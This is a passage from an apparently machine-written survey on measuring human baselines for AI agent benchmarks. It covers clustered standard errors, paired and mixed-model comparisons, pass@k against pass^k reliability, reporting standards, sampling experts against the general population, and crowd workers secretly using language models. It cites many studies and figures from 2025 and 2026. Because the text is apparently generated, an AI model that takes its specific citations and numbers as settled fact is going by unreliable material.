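Here $n$ is the number of scores, and $D_c$ is the sum of the differences between each score in cluster $c$ and the overall average. If one worker's scores are mostly above the average and another's mostly below, the differences within each cluster add up instead of canceling out, and the standard error grows. Miller's clusters are related questions, such as several about one passage of text, but one person's episodes form a cluster in the same way. On one reading test, Miller's clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, close to the ratio of 3.3 for WebShop. With few clusters, the formula tends to underestimate the standard error, and for WebShop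 it would give about 6.9 points instead of 7.4.

Software such as *evalci* (2026) estimates the same uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole clusters at random. For a human baseline, this means drawing eight workers with replacement, keeping each worker's episodes together, and measuring how much the average varies between draws. This method requires each worker's results, which Yao and colleagues don't report.

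Researchers can also work out in advance how many people they need. If the standard deviation between people is 21 points, they need about 49 people for a standard error of 3 points. *PICon* (2026), a study of chatbots that play a persona, instead recruited people in waves until the human scores stopped changing much, which happened at 63 people. That is a weak test because each pool contains the previous one. The last ten people made up only 16% of the final pool, so their scores would have had to be very unusual to change the average much.

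### Comparing people and agents on the same tasks

When people and an agent attempt the same tasks, it is better to subtract their scores task by task than to compare two averages. A task that is hard for both then has little effect on the difference. Miller gives the standard error of a paired comparison as

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2 \cdot SE_A \cdot SE_B \cdot r}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If both averages have a standard error of 2.2 points, the difference has a standard error of 3.2 points without pairing and 2.2 points with a correlation of 0.5. Comparisons such as GPT-5.4's with the OSWorld students would benefit from this. But pairing removes only the uncertainty about task difficulty. If the people happened to be unusually good or careless, every paired difference is off in the same direction.

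A mixed model deals with people and tasks together. A simple version for pass-or-fail results is

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \mu + \alpha + u_{\text{person}} + v_{\text{task}}$$

In this model, the chance of success $p$ depends on a general level $\mu$, whether a person or the agent made the attempt ($\alpha$), how good that person is ($u$) and how easy the task is ($v$). The model treats the people and tasks as samples from larger groups and estimates how much each varies, so it can adjust for someone who happened to get harder tasks. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used a model of this type and found that it fit the data clearly worse when either the differences between participants or those between items were left out. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) also compared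 people with language models this way.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that the usual mixed model assumes the same degree of similarity within every cluster, whereas Miller's formula takes the similarity directly from the data. The two can disagree if, for example, one worker makes the same mistake every time and the others vary. A mixed model also can't recover information that the study never collected. In OSWorld, a single student apparently attempted each task, so nobody can tell whether a particular failure was due to the task's difficulty or to the student.

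### One success or success every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent can repeat its successes. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of them does. For a task with a chance of success $p$ on each independent attempt,

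$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k$$

and the benchmark's score is the average over tasks. In practice $p$ is unknown, so researchers run each task $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If an agent has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at any task, its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) is 87.5%, and its chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3) is 12.5%. Another agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so both of its scores are 50%. The two agents have the same average success rate, but only the second has tasks it can be relied on to complete.

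Real agents differ in the same way. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, but only 17.60% in all 20 runs (pass^20). GPT-6 Astra had the fifth-highest average success rate, 58.31%, but the second-highest pass^20, 46.89%. If its chance of success had been 58.31% on every task, it would almost never have succeeded 20 times in a row, so most of its successes must come from tasks it solves nearly every time.

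An agent's success rate can stay the same while its results on individual tasks change. In *ComponentBench*, GPT-5 mini solved 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks had different results. It solved 43.9% both times and 61.2% at least once. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) adds statistical tests for individual tasks, which can detect when an agent has become more reliable on some and less reliable on others.

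Some human scores resemble pass@k, but with different people in place of repeated attempts. For example, 98.8% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles were solved by at least one person, with more than ten people per puzzle on average. It would be fairer to compare this figure with an agent's best result in ten runs than with a single run.

### What people can repeat

A person's second attempt at a task is not independent of the first, so $p^k$ doesn't apply. Researchers can erase an agent's memory between attempts, but a person who has found the right sneakers will remember them. When participants in the study by Yin and colleagues immediately repeated a task, their median time fell by more than half. Mistakes can carry over too, since someone who misread an instruction may well misread it the same way again.

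Researchers can instead give each person several different tasks of the same type and difficulty, such as buying five items that each have three requirements and a price limit. The share of people who complete all five is comparable to pass^5 if the agent gets the same set. The tasks need testing beforehand, because even WebArena tasks from the same template can differ a lot in difficulty. Researchers can also repeat a task after several weeks, with other tasks in between, though people may still remember an unusual one.

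Splitting each person's episodes into two random halves can show whether the differences between people are real or luck. They are real if the people who do well in one half also do well in the other. But the split doesn't show whether someone would pass the same task twice. The spread of one person's pass-or-fail results doesn't show this either, because it depends only on their success rate. The standard deviations published for WebShop's best and worst workers can't replace repeated comparable tasks.

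*ComponentBench* shows that people can differ very little on easy tasks, such as filtering a table or setting a date. The three annotators who completed all 278 tasks averaged 2.92, 2.90 and 3.14 actions, and any two of them used the same number of actions on 71% to 84% of tasks. Even on the tasks they solved, the agents took 1.27 to 3.02 times as many actions as people, so the choice of reference annotator makes little difference.

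Each annotator did every task twice, and the researchers kept the shorter successful attempt. This removes some detours and accidental clicks, so the annotators look a little more uniform than they were. It also makes the 100% completion rate closer to a pass@2 than to a single-attempt success rate. The effect is probably small with tasks this short, but keeping the better of two attempts could change the results considerably on WebShop, where workers' success rates differed by almost 60 points.

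### What benchmark reports leave out

Readers can judge these uncertainties only if a report describes the human study. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and 28 of those gave a score without the number of participants. One report stated a time constraint, and one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues note that the studies may have been careful, but readers cannot tell from the reports.

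To measure how much such details matter, they then tested 153 people on 960 image questions, most of which had two possible answers. Online participants answered 66.9% correctly when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and the question only afterward, and 81.0% when they read the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked. On one benchmark, the gap between conditions was 24 points. Thirteen of 20 models scored higher than people did in the first condition, but only six scored higher than people did in the second.

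Few benchmark designers would limit people to 80 milliseconds, so these gaps exaggerate the differences between realistic studies. With unlimited viewing time, showing the question first raised accuracy by 5.2 points, still enough to change the order of closely matched models. Kang and colleagues recommend that condition as the standard and ask that reports include the number of participants per item and how often they agreed. They don't consider the resulting accuracy an upper limit for people, because participants couldn't zoom in on small details.

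The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* is more demanding. A report must at least state the number of participants, their qualifications and scores, the time they had and the resources they could use. For full credit, it must also cover recruitment, statistical uncertainty, differences between the human and AI tests, incentives, and the time people actually spent on a typical question. A report without a human baseline must explain why and offer another way to interpret the model's score. Credit depends only on the reporting, so a poor study can earn full credit if its report is complete.

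Neither source specifically covers agent benchmarks. The audit covers only questions about images, and *STREAM* covers only chemistry and biology, although its developers expect it to be easy to extend. For agent tasks, a report would also need to state how many episodes each person attempted, any limit on steps, and whether the environment was reset between people. A table of each person's result on each task would be even more useful, because readers could calculate clustered standard errors and paired differences themselves.

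*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, omits a human baseline on the grounds that the result would depend on the modelers' experience, their time, and whether someone reviewed their work, and that there is no standard choice of these conditions. It instead gives estimates of how long each task takes a person. The concern is legitimate, but an agent's score also depends on conditions, such as its tools and budget, and the usual solution is to report them.

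### Whom to sample

Researchers also disagree about which people AI should be compared with. Burnell and colleagues chose a representative sample of educated adults because they want to compare AI with the full range of human abilities. They set a minimum level of education because many practical situations require knowledge people usually acquire through school and adult life. *STREAM* instead describes experts, meaning people with professional skill, as the most informative group for most chemical and biological evaluations, because expert performance is often the threshold for concern.

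A representative sample could be almost useless on specialized tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, highly skilled people from other fields answered 21.9% correctly, while specialists scored 81.2% in one study and 69.7% in another. A model could outperform nearly all adults on such questions and still be worse than anyone who works in the field. Everyday tasks such as online shopping have no obvious profession to recruit from, so a broad sample makes more sense. The two specialist scores also show that "expert" doesn't define a single level of performance.

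Burnell and colleagues propose estimating the percentage of people that a system outperforms. This takes a large sample when that percentage is high. Even if an agent clearly outperformed all eight WebShop workers, and they were a random sample, we could be 95% confident only that it outperforms at least 69% of such workers ($0.05^{1/8} \approx 0.69$). To show with the same confidence that it outperforms at least 99%, it would have to beat everyone in a sample of about 300.

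The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to avoid choosing between groups of people by placing several of them on one scale. It used a statistical method that estimates model capability and benchmark difficulty together, even when the models took different tests. It added published human scores by treating each group of people as another model.

| Capability score | People or model at this level |
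|---|---|
| 4.53 | Top performers |
| 2.97 | Committees of domain experts |
| 2.81 | GPT-5 |
| 2.54 | Individual domain experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 1.54 | Skilled generalists |
| 0.55 | Average people |

Both models in the table are now old. The OSWorld students count as skilled generalists.

A reader objected that models can't have passed average people, generalists and experts, because these people are all still employable. In the reader's view, the results show only that AI can do increasingly complex tasks, and the labels obscure this. The Lab replied that the levels refer to technical and scientific benchmark skills and don't imply that a model can replace anyone. It defended the comparison because real experts had taken these tests, with limited time, and scored below the leading models. That is a fair defense of the data, but someone who sees only "domain expert" on a chart will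 probably think it means more than benchmark skills.

Most groups also have only two to four scores, and the top-performer level is based on two. One of these is a mathematics olympiad medalist's score on all levels of the MATH test, which the Lab uses as a score on the hardest level alone. The Lab's forecast that models will reach the top-performer level by October 2027 is therefore less certain than its published interval of May 2027 to March 2028 implies.

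Whether the groups rank in a sensible order also depends on which benchmarks are included. The Lab left out eight of the 38, mostly common-sense tests that are easy for people and hard for AI. With all 38 included, average people ranked above the experts. The average people had taken many of the common-sense tests and none of the hardest scientific ones, so their ratings rose for solving what models found difficult. Adding estimates for some missing scores put most of the expert groups back above them, but the average people still ranked too high. A single scale can't place people reliably unless the same groups take both kinds of test.

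### Crowd workers who use language models

A human baseline can also include work by AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports surveys from mid-2025 that checked for signs of AI use, such as copying the questions and pasting in long answers. In the same five-minute survey, the researchers flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, where WebShop's workers came from. They couldn't confirm who had used AI, and 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may not have been separate people.

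Other recent figures for AI use among online participants are also low. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a detection program flagged 92 of 1,500 participants, or 6.1%. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that few submissions involve AI, but that researchers routinely approve the ones that do. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. This is a share of researchers, not of workers, so it doesn't conflict with the lower figures.

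If a share $f$ of the participants simply submit a model's work, the measured score is

$$(1-f) \cdot h + f \cdot m$$

where $h$ is the success rate of unaided people and $m$ that of the model. With $h = 50\%$ and $m = 85\%$, the baseline rises to 52.8% if 8% of participants do this and to 79.3% if 83.7% do. The agent is then competing partly against another model, and its lead over people looks too small. With a weaker model, the baseline would be too low.

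A single person can noticeably change a small group's average. If 8% of potential participants use AI, about half of groups of eight will include at least one AI user. In the example above, one AI user would raise the group's average by 4.4 points.

These surveys involved writing tasks, where workers can easily paste in an answer. To automate the task in WebShop, a worker would need a program that operates the browser, and the original workers took part in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Agents that can use a browser are now common, so workers in a repeat of the study on Mechanical Turk could have an agent do the task for them.

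Detecting participants' use of AI is difficult. Many of the researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues treated unusually fast answers as a warning sign, but the participants flagged by Xu and Malkin took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes instead of six. They also did worse than the others (67.4% against 90.9%) on a reading check that current models pass easily. These differences may reflect the platforms more than the use of AI, since 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk and most of the unflagged participants came from Prolific.

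Attempts to stop participants from using AI have had mixed results. Xu and Malkin flagged nobody for AI use when they asked Prolific participants not to use it, compared with four of 50 without the request, a difference that could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce AI use, but 29.4% of the responses were of low quality, such as "yes" to an open question. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) used stricter safeguards to keep AI out of its group without AI access. Participants worked in full-screen mode and couldn't paste text, and the researchers saved a snapshot of their writing every five seconds. In one of its two studies, these safeguards led to the removal of 35 workers.

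*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) instead let its 420 Prolific participants use AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. Their scores show how well people do with tools they might normally have, which is useful for some purposes, but can't show how well they do without AI.
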